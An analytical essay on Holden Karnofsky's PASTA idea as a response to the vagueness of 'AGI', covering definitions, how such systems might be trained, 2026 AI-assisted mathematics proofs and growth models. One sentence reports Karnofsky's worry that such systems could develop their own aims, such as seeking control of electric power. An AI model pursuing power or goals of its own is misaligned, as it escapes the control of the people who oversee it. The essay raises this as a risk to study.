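# Karnofsky's PASTA and the objection that AGI is ill-defined

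## The objection to "AGI" and Karnofsky's change of terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Researchers have never agreed on a precise definition or a test for it. This is a particular problem for forecasters, because they need a definite event to predict, and critics doubt that the arrival of AGI is one.

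In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed forecasting PASTA instead of AGI. PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", is AI, in one system or many, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. How much this change of terms helps depends on what is wrong with "AGI", and critics make different complaints about it.

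The term "AGI" has been vague since it was introduced. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, gave the name to a previously unnamed body of research to distinguish it from "narrow AI". The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. In the book's first pages, the editors conceded that "general intelligence" is "not a fully well-defined term" and that researchers mean different things by it. Their own loose definition required "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding and an ability to solve a variety of complex problems, which leaves readers to decide what degree is reasonable.

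### What critics hold against "AGI"

The most common complaint is that people don't agree on where the threshold for AGI lies. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made this case in a 2026 essay. Some people use the term for AI that matches humans, and others for AI that exceeds them. Definitions also differ on whether this applies to all tasks, all cognitive tasks, or only most cognitive tasks. Some people test for economically valuable work, and others for the ability to learn new things as efficiently as a person does. These differences matter because AI is far better at some things than at others, so it may meet one definition years before it meets the next. If it had improved evenly, from something like a preschooler to something like a PhD graduate, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept, clear enough to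 refer to when AI was far from it, but she thinks the best current systems are already inside the cloud.

Events later that year supported her view. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold. George Musser wrote the same month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacked essential faculties. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, hold that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the people who offer them. If they are right about those interests,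 that helps to explain why the disagreement persists, but it does not make the threshold any more or less vague.

Forecasts of AGI vary widely with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The two milestones sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. Framing the question about a single milestone differently can move the answer by another ten to 15 years. A date for "AGI" therefore means little until the forecaster defines the term. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people who share a definition, work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions,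 so agreeing on a definition would remove some of the disagreement but leave much of it unresolved.

A more radical objection is that general intelligence is not a coherent property, or not one worth aiming for. Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, one of them the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make this objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution fitted humans to a limited set of tasks, and that humans feel general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. An easily written program can now beat him, so he is good at chess only by the standards of humans, who are bad at it.

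They then ask whether each existing definition is feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They argue that definitions covering every computable task are not feasible, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for any one of them. Definitions that take human abilities as the standard are inconsistent, because they call those abilities "general" when they are not. Definitions based on performance are hard to assess, because the list of things to test keeps growing. OpenAI's well-known wording, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", appears twice in their table of failures, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess.

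Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They said it conflates general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no real brain has enough of any of these, so humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

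If they are right about that, "general" is a poor word, but there is still something to forecast, because one can ask when machines will do the things that humans do, whatever the right name for that range may be. Long before, Goertzel had called "general" problematic in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, since no real intelligence will ever be totally general, though he added that some systems can still be more general than others. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to hear that they are quibbling over semantics, and they answer that semantics matter a great deal when a field names its end goal. That may well be so, but it is a reason for researchers to choose their goals carefully, and it has less force against someone who only wants to predict what will happen. Goldfeder and colleagues also maintain that an AI need not be general to be "groundbreaking and powerful", which is the premise Karnofsky's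 argument needs.

The remaining complaint, that nobody could ever settle a forecast about AGI, is too strong if taken literally, because anyone can write down criteria and wait. The AGI Society comes close to making this complaint when it states that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Sarma and colleagues note that, as a result, the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's record, though they still think such forecasts are useful, mainly as scenarios to plan around. The forecasting platform Metaculus has written down criteria. One of its questions requires a single unified system that can, among other things, survive a two-hour Turing test against hostile judges and assemble a scale model of a Ferrari. People will be able to agree whether that has happened, but they may disagree about whether it matters, since AI could upend the economy before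 any single system can build the car. The difficulty is that the more exactly a forecaster defines the event, the more easily it can differ from what people were worried or excited about.

### Transformative AI, defined by its effects

Karnofsky had stopped relying on the term AGI well before any of these statements, and for a different reason. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much good or harm advanced AI might do, so he looked for a category based on impact. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) proposed the term "transformative AI" and gave two definitions. The rough one covers AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

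Since this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems could fulfill "all the necessary functions of human scientists", without human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of total world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing humans.
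- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky's 2016 description of AI scientists is the forerunner of PASTA. He explained that the systems need only be capable of working unaided. In practice, human scientists might stay involved and speed up the work further. He included this condition to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016, which could assist with research but could not carry it out. PASTA requires only that AI be able to do the scientists' work, whereas the 2016 description also required the work to yield a technology that later observers would credit with a historic transition.

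Karnofsky called transformative AI "a less restrictive term" than three others then in use, and he quoted a definition of each. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. AGI, as Wikipedia then defined it, could perform any intellectual task that a human can. High-level machine intelligence can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Anything that fits one of these definitions would probably meet the jobs-and-wages description, and so be transformative. But an AI could be transformative without fitting any of them, because it might have an enormous effect through a small number of domains. For example, Karnofsky imagined systems that lack many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and that speed up science as much as the Scientific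 Revolution did.

This has a simple consequence for forecasting. If every AGI would count as transformative AI, then for any year *t*

P(transformative AI by *t*) ≥ P(AGI by *t*),

so evidence that AGI may come soon is also evidence about transformative AI, and any other route to a transition only adds to the probability. Karnofsky reasoned in this way about a survey in which leading researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). He had serious reservations about the survey, which he thought had collected off-the-cuff answers, but he took it as some support for his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The inequality is only approximate, as he wrote that AGI would "likely" qualify. An AGI that cost far more to run than a human worker, for example, would fail the jobs-and-wages description.

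Defining AI by its effects avoids some old arguments about whether a system is conscious or has emotions, and how much its mind resembles a human one. But it raises the question of which transitions count as comparable to the industrial revolution, and Karnofsky admitted that even the detailed definition was "far from precise". Three years later, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that writers were using "transformative AI" for impacts ranging from that of electricity to that of the agricultural revolution. They approved of the term because it includes AI that is neither human-level nor general. But they judged the usual broad definitions unsuitable for forecasting, and proposed reserving "radically transformative AI" for changes on the scale Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across the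 definition misunderstood it, probably because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had led them to expect something much smaller. On this evidence, "transformative AI" is still a vague term, but the vagueness is now about a system's effects rather than the system itself.

### Leaving AGI out of the argument

The post on PASTA belongs to "The Most Important Century", a series on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes arguing that this century could be the most important in history. Earlier in the series, he argued that the scarcity of human minds limits innovation and that a technology that removed this limit could set off explosive growth. The PASTA post is the first of four on forecasting, which summarize hundreds of pages of technical reports on when someone will develop transformative AI. It describes one kind of AI that Karnofsky thinks could be transformative, how developers might build it, and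 what it could lead to. The other three posts argue that PASTA is more likely than not to arrive this century.

Karnofsky explained that with the new term he was "partly trying to get rid of some unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI. He thought this century could be the most important of all centuries even if nobody ever built AGI. A less general kind of AI "would be plenty for that", and he thought PASTA might be one. He doesn't say what the baggage was. In 2016 he had wanted to set aside machine consciousness and other debates with little bearing on AI's impact, so he may have meant something similar.

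In this post, Karnofsky argues that his conclusion does not require AGI, not that AGI is ill-defined. He does not compare definitions of AGI or ask whether anyone could settle a forecast about it, and he could have made the same argument if everyone had agreed on what AGI was.

Still, one can use the post to answer the charge of vagueness. If the case for an extraordinary century depends on PASTA, then proving that "AGI" is meaningless does not refute any of its premises. This answer works only if one can define PASTA without relying on AGI, and clearly enough to forecast it. Toner, who does not mention PASTA, similarly recommends that people who expect a radical change name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research and development.

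Later readers helped make PASTA an answer to the objection. In September 2025 Katalina Hernández, a lawyer, published *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* on the forum LessWrong. Some proposals for a ban define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, and Hernández objected that a rule defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the harm is done. Nuclear treaties use quantities that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and she wanted similarly precise thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities. In the comments, one reader proposed dropping "AI" and "AGI" altogether because they were old words overloaded with contradictory meanings. Another replied that they had always read PASTA as a way of doing this. It had seemed to them the right first draft of an operational definition of transformative AI, and they were puzzled that hardly anyone outside Open Philanthropy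 had adopted it. The first reader was not convinced that it was quite the right definition, and partly blamed the acronym for its neglect.

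## What PASTA is, and whether it is narrower than AGI

Karnofsky defined PASTA as AI able to "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. The wording is informal, but nearly every part of it affects what counts as PASTA.

The phrase "all of the human activities" makes the definition demanding. In a January report on AI as a scientific collaborator, OpenAI (2026) listed work that slows researchers down, such as reading huge literatures, turning ideas into mathematics and code, checking calculations and deciding which experiments look most promising. AI could help with all of these and still not be PASTA if scientists had to do part of the work themselves. Karnofsky required this much because anything less would leave the scarcity of human minds as the limit on innovation. Computers already played a role in research in 2021, but they could not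 do everything it takes to have new ideas and to get themselves copied more efficiently. The word "essentially" loosens the requirement a little, but he didn't say how much work people may still do, which could matter a lot if the remaining tasks are slow.

The phrase "needed to speed up" limits the range of work PASTA has to cover. Scientists also teach undergraduates and sit on hiring committees, but AI could leave that to them without slowing research. It is less clear whether the work includes handling equipment. Karnofsky's examples are mostly intellectual, such as writing papers and designing experiments. If running the experiments also counts, PASTA needs capable robots. AGI does not, at least if it means AI that can do the full range of *intellectual* tasks. So PASTA may demand less than AGI in most respects but more in robotics.

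Finally, PASTA can be a collection of systems. One AI could propose hypotheses, another could check the calculations and another could design the apparatus, and together they could be PASTA even if none of them could do science alone. Definitions of AGI often require more unity. For example, only a single unified system counts for the Metaculus question about the model Ferrari.

### Defining AI by the work it does

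People usually define AGI by how widely a system can reason, learn and solve problems. Karnofsky had earlier defined transformative AI by its effects on the world, but he defines PASTA by the work that AI can do.

AI could qualify as PASTA or AGI without having much effect on the world. Suppose a company builds AI that can do all the work of research, but governments forbid anyone to use it. The AI would be PASTA, but it would not be transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition because it would not cause a historic transition. Likewise, an AGI that was too expensive to run would hardly speed up science.

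Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has complained that too many definitions in this area, including that of "transformative AI", refer to outcomes rather than processes. He accepted that such definitions make it clearer what people are talking about, but worried that they make it harder to understand how and why the outcome might come about. Someone who expects AGI knows roughly which variables to watch, whereas many kinds of technology could be transformative, and whether they are may depend as much on politics and economics as on the technology. One reply is that nobody fully understands the mechanism of intelligence, and that an honest description of the outcome is better than a made-up story about the process. A forecaster can also define the outcome first and then study the processes that might lead to it.

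PASTA avoids part of this complaint. Forecasters can list the tasks that research involves and ask which of them AI can do, without predicting how governments or markets will respond. But despite the word "process" in its name, the definition doesn't specify how the AI would work. Anyone who shares Ngo's concern will want an account of how developers might build PASTA, and Karnofsky sketched one.

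### How developers might build PASTA

Karnofsky started with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its first moves were random. After each game, the training process adjusted the connections in its neural network to make it better at judging which side was likely to win. He then imagined an AI that plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers, adding notes to a file, and writing designs and instructions for new experiments. A panel of human judges would rate how fast its work was advancing science, and training would make highly rated moves more likely.

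Karnofsky called this "wildly impractical" and meant it only to illustrate what training might aim at. One difficulty is that judges may need years to tell whether a piece of research was any good.

Karnofsky expected developers to divide the problem up. They could train different AIs for different roles, such as writing papers or critiquing blueprints, using data from people who already do those jobs. Once enough roles had a capable AI, developers could train "manager" AIs to allocate and oversee the work. AIs could also replace the human judges. One might assess whether a paper contains original ideas and another whether it contains errors, and their verdicts could train a third AI to write papers that are both original and correct. To train the judge of originality, Karnofsky suggested that one AI could rate papers by how later papers cite them, and its ratings could teach another AI to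 judge originality without waiting for the citations.

He also described a different route, in which an AI might first use a lot of trial and error to acquire generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming solutions to a problem. It could then learn a science about as efficiently as a student does.

Karnofsky expected PASTA to emerge as companies built AI systems for many purposes, each with its own source of revenue, rather than from a single, deliberate project. The systems would take on broader tasks over time, until some set of them could do everything in science and technology that had once required a human. He also thought that such systems might develop dangerous aims of their own. For example, they might come to seek control of electric power because gaining it had often gone along with success in training.

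Whether PASTA is narrower than AGI depends on which of these routes produces it. A team of specialized AIs could work without any one of them looking general. But an AI that can learn any science from textbooks and brainstorm like a person sounds very much like AGI, so Karnofsky was right to say only that PASTA "might be" narrower.

### Whether science takes general intelligence

PASTA requires less than AGI by definition. Apart from laboratory work, the tasks that speed up science are a subset of the intellectual tasks humans can do, so any affordable AI that could do the full range could also do the scientific ones. The important question is whether developers can build AI that does the scientific tasks without also making it able to do nearly everything else.

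People may use "general" to mean that a single system has general ability, or that many systems have it between them, even though each can do only a few things.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes in detail how many AI systems might together automate scientific and technological advancement. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service performs a bounded task, such as translation. A translation system may need broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it uses that knowledge only to translate text. Drexler pointed out that developing AI also consists of bounded tasks, including interpreting what a client wants, suggesting designs, building and testing systems, and upgrading them after feedback. As AI services take over more of these tasks, AI improves faster, and better AI can take over still more of them, without any single agent having to rewrite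 itself. Drexler expected high-level services to come before any AGI agent, and he thought such an agent would then add little value.

This supports Karnofsky's decision to count collections of systems. It gives less support to the claim that PASTA is narrower than AGI, because Drexler presents his services as general intelligence in his subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. The services include developing new services, so together they could eventually cover almost any task people want done. A PASTA of this kind would be narrower than AGI only until people used it for work outside science.

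Developers now commonly train one large model on very broad data and then adapt it to many tasks, whereas many readers of Drexler's report imagined that developers would train a separate model for each task.

Rob Bensinger predicted something like this in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. By general intelligence he usually means whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, although evolution never selected them for either. Abilities that evolved to solve other problems happened to work for all the sciences at once. Bensinger therefore expects that AI will match smart humans across all the work of even one hard science only after someone has built what he calls "STEM-level AGI". He accepts that a narrow system might do it in principle, but he very strongly expects people to find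 a general reasoner first, as evolution did.

The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but it does not prove much about engineers, because they can train a model on a million chemistry papers and evolution could not do that with a brain. The trend toward large general models is better evidence, since developers could have built narrow systems but mostly found general ones more useful. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the related claim that AI able to replace researchers could also replace most other workers.

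The disagreement is also smaller than it looks because Bensinger defines STEM-level AGI by its scientific ability. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, also from 2023, he defined it as having the basic mental machinery for "par-human reasoning about all the hard sciences". He expects such systems to be good at other things, but his definition doesn't require it. The main difference from PASTA is that his definition refers to mental machinery rather than work. A system could have the machinery but lack the knowledge, just as many clever people could learn physics but haven't. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the system has to match, or whether it has to match one person or all of humanity together.

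If Bensinger is right, PASTA will not arrive before AGI as he defines it, so Karnofsky cannot treat PASTA as more likely on the grounds that it is easier to achieve. But Karnofsky still would not need the term "AGI" in his argument, because he could describe the event as the automation of research.

Other critics think that science is a poor candidate for early automation. In a 2024 debate about the AI researcher François Chollet, one skeptic thought that science was probably the last thing anyone could automate, since it requires people to form beliefs about the world, revise them in light of evidence and sometimes make radical shifts. Chollet prefers to define AGI as a system that can acquire new skills efficiently and solve open-ended problems. Innovation is a clear example of an open-ended problem, so PASTA would probably have to be AGI by this definition. If automating AI research alone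 required AGI, it wouldn't help to say that this is "all it takes".

The same skeptic made a more ambitious argument, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, that nobody can automate the growth of knowledge because nobody can predict it. This inference is weak, because AlphaZero's programmers could not predict its best moves, yet it played chess without their help. The skeptic accepted that a digital copy of a scientist could do research, and objected only to calling this "automation". The word makes no difference for Karnofsky's purposes, because he expected digital people to speed up innovation in the same way as PASTA.

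### Mathematics in 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence on these questions, because AI had begun to do the hardest work in one field, mathematics, while people did much of the rest. In May, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results in areas as far apart as group theory and lattice cryptography. Two more famous problems were resolved in the autumn.

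The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and, under a smooth force, reaches unbounded speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents, which could run code and send one another messages, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

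The company's staff also chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of each, so that some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others tried to disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

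The agents also built on earlier human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof relied heavily on a method devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite cascade of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, but this required a force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth.

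In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. He said in a statement that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's model (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought was probably more Lean than humans had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

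In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof still has no version that a person could read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why.

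These results are strong evidence against the idea that original science must come last. Few research tasks are more creative or open-ended than proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, and AI played a central part in this while people were still arguing about whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) quotes a profile in which the mathematician Terence Tao looks forward to "big mathematics", with humans keeping the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. Claude's late suggestion is a challenge to that proposed division of labor, because it is hard to classify as purely technical.

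The evidence on narrowness favors Bensinger more than Drexler. Claude is a general-purpose model, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked as a group but all ran on versions of one model. Neither result came from a team of narrow specialists, the kind Karnofsky thought developers might train.

Conclusions about full automation are harder to draw. Mathematicians need no laboratory and can check proofs almost perfectly with Lean, while most sciences would have to rely on something closer to Karnofsky's fallible AI judges. Even in mathematics, Quanta Magazine notes, people must check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. People also did much of the work of choosing problems, and the work of explanation has yet to be done. Anthropic (2026) suggested in February that the harder part of research is "figuring out what the question actually is".

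AI may still have been able to do these things. OpenAI's staff steered their agents because they wanted an answer, and they reported no comparison with agents working without guidance. An AI also did some of the steering. But choosing a good problem may require a sense of what other fields need and what people care about, which is much broader than skill at proofs. If so, the last parts of research to be automated would also be the ones that require the most general ability.

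## Whether automating science would be enough for explosive change

If developers build PASTA, whether or not it is AGI, Karnofsky's conclusion still depends on the claim that automating research would be enough to transform the world. Economists usually discuss this as a question about explosive growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. According to Open Philanthropy, which published the report, the world economy would then double every two or three years.

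### The feedback loop

Karnofsky made the argument in *The Duplicator* using a machine from the comic strip Calvin and Hobbes that instantly copies people. People have ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output is used to make more people, who have more ideas. In his toy example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources, each new duplicate takes ten units to make, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year. The numbers eventually grew too large for his spreadsheet. When he made the population grow at a steady exponential rate instead, the spreadsheet handled about 1,000 simulated years without that problem.

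A loop like this may have operated for most of history, when extra food allowed people to raise more children. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve to output since 10,000 BCE. If the curve is extended, output approaches infinity by 2047. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, but Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such a curve can describe a period of growth well even though something will probably stop that growth.

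Growth stopped accelerating long ago. From about 1880, people had fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900.

PASTA could restore the feedback loop, because output can buy computers that run more PASTA. A child takes decades to become a scientist, whereas a copy of an AI could start work at once. Karnofsky adds that PASTA could make temporary copies of itself, run them at different speeds and edit its own "mind" to do better research. But he doesn't think it would have to become smarter than people, only as good as they are at making more PASTA.

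The historical evidence for this is suggestive but not strong, since there is still debate about whether past growth followed Roodman's curve. Davidson also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, although nobody had prompted them to think about advanced AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too.

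### When the loop accelerates

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. Growth economists represent this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ,

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the pace at which it improves, and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, and a negative φ means that past discoveries make new ones harder.

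If the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate n, and φ is below 1, technology eventually improves at a rate of λn/(1−φ) a year. Progress then depends on population growth and slows toward zero if the population stops growing, which is why Davidson took stagnation seriously.

Now suppose that machines do all the research and that people buy the machines with output, but that making goods still takes human labor. Output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labor and α is about a third. Growth keeps accelerating only if

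λ/(1−α) > 1−φ.

To see why, one can follow a 1% improvement in technology around the loop. It raises output by 1/(1−α) percent, or 1.5%, once firms have built the extra equipment that the higher output pays for. Research spending also rises by 1.5%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which makes the right-hand side 3. A 1% increase in research then eventually improves technology by a third of a percent, so the extra 1.5% improves it by half a percent. The next round adds a quarter of a percent, and so on. The total, including the initial 1%, comes to 2%, so automating research would double the long-run pace of progress but not make it explode.

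The estimates are uncertain, but the left-hand side would have to double to change the result. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in US private business at 42% in 2023, and using that figure for α raises the left-hand side only to 1.7.

The result changes if machines also take over the production of goods. In this model that means a larger α, and growth explodes once α passes two-thirds. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, also allow for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, and Davidson likewise assumes that AI can replace people in both. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a literature review that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

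PASTA by definition automates only research, so Karnofsky's argument needs another step. He could reply that PASTA would soon invent robots or digital people to do everyone else's work. That seems plausible, but the timing of explosive change would then depend on how quickly anyone could build them.

### Cheaper chips and better software

The calculation above also assumes that a given amount of output always buys the same amount of research. This is probably wrong for AI researchers, since better chips and more efficient software would let the same money run more of them. PASTA would be working on both, which adds a second feedback loop. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI may be different because it could do much more of the work of producing its successor.

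Ord describes a simple case in which the stock of computers, C, stays fixed and A stands for how efficiently AI uses them. The amount of AI research is then C × A, and putting this in place of R gives

dA/dt = C^λ × A^(λ+φ).

Progress accelerates if λ exceeds 1−φ. It would not accelerate if the economy-wide figure of 3 applied to software, but software ideas may get harder to find at a different rate. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), report that the software loop would have about an even chance of sustaining itself if it needed only researchers' effort. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for a loop through better chip technology and 80% for one through making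 more chips.

These loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where advances in one make research in the others more productive and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

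Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software loop would produce much progress, because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Of the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in that computing power and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year. If insight can replace experiments only as well as machines replace workers in US manufacturing, the loop would slow to a stop before making AI ten times more efficient. But they know of no good estimate for AI research itself, so using the manufacturing figure is a guess.

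Ord adds that each trip around the loop takes time, for example to train a new model. Growth can become infinite by a given date only if that time shrinks toward zero. Explosive growth in Davidson's sense requires much less. If each trip took five years, output would have to grow 3.7-fold per trip to average 30% a year.

Even a loop that fizzles out could have enormous effects. Suppose technology has been improving at 1% a year, and cheap AI makes research effort 1,000 times larger and keeps it there. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, technology would triple in the first year and reach 6.7 times its starting level after ten. By then it would be improving by less than 4% a year, but the decade's progress would have taken about 190 years at the old rate. This would suit Karnofsky's purposes almost as well as endless acceleration. But this requires every part of research to speed up, including the parts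 that take place outside a computer.

### Drug trials, wood and other slow steps

In a New York Times interview, *Transcript: Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), the journalist Ezra Klein was unsure whether ideas alone could raise economic growth very much, since growth figures measure what people produce and consume. Better analysis could lead to better drugs, he said, but companies still have to test them on human beings, which slows everything down. People also still need wood to build houses and workers to build cars.

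Karnofsky accepted that clinical trials might always limit medical progress. But he said that with enough minds and simulations, researchers could come up with a very large number of candidate drugs at once, and people might then have to wait only a few years for the results. He also expected AI to make clean energy very cheap, mainly through better solar panels. He thought the metal, electricity and cooling needed to run more AI would be much easier to supply than everything humans need. If none of the new wealth improved human lives, he thought that would be "really bad news" rather than a reason to ignore the possibility.

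Karnofsky's answer on drugs works if trials can run at the same time. Ten thousand trials need not take longer than ten, but they need far more patients, doctors and hospital beds, and he did not explain where these would come from. Klein's objection therefore has some force against the claim that medicine would speed up a thousandfold, but much less against the claim that it would speed up a lot.

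Simple arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, shows how much a slow step matters. Imagine a project that takes 100 days. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the other ten days remain, so the project can go at most ten times faster. In general, automating a share s of the work allows a speed-up of at most

1/(1−s).

Automating 99% of the work allows a hundredfold speed-up, and a thousandfold speed-up requires automating 99.9%. Because Karnofsky's definition of PASTA includes the word "essentially", AI that did all but 1% of research might seem to qualify. Yet it could not produce the burst of progress described above unless people found a way to shorten or avoid the last 1%.

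### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They treat tasks as "weak links": doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back total output. Their main estimate is that output would rise by only 2% if AI became infinitely productive at the software industry's tasks, which account for about 2% of US output. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive labor, which accounts for about a third of output, output would rise by 50%. These figures may be too low because the calculation keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, even though people who used to do cognitive work could move into those tasks.

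They also simulate the coming decades, assuming that automation continues in line with its history since 1950. They measured that history partly by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did at different dates. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but eventually falls to 0.5% a year if people always have to do 3% of them. Even so, output per person is almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti call their results "very preliminary" and expect the numbers to change.

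This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy soon if it spreads as earlier machines did. It is less relevant to PASTA, because Jones and Tonetti's model uses a single process of automation for both goods and ideas, so it cannot represent a world in which AI takes over research while people still do most other work. Jones and Tonetti show that gradual automation has gradual effects, but Karnofsky asked what would happen once AI could do all the research.

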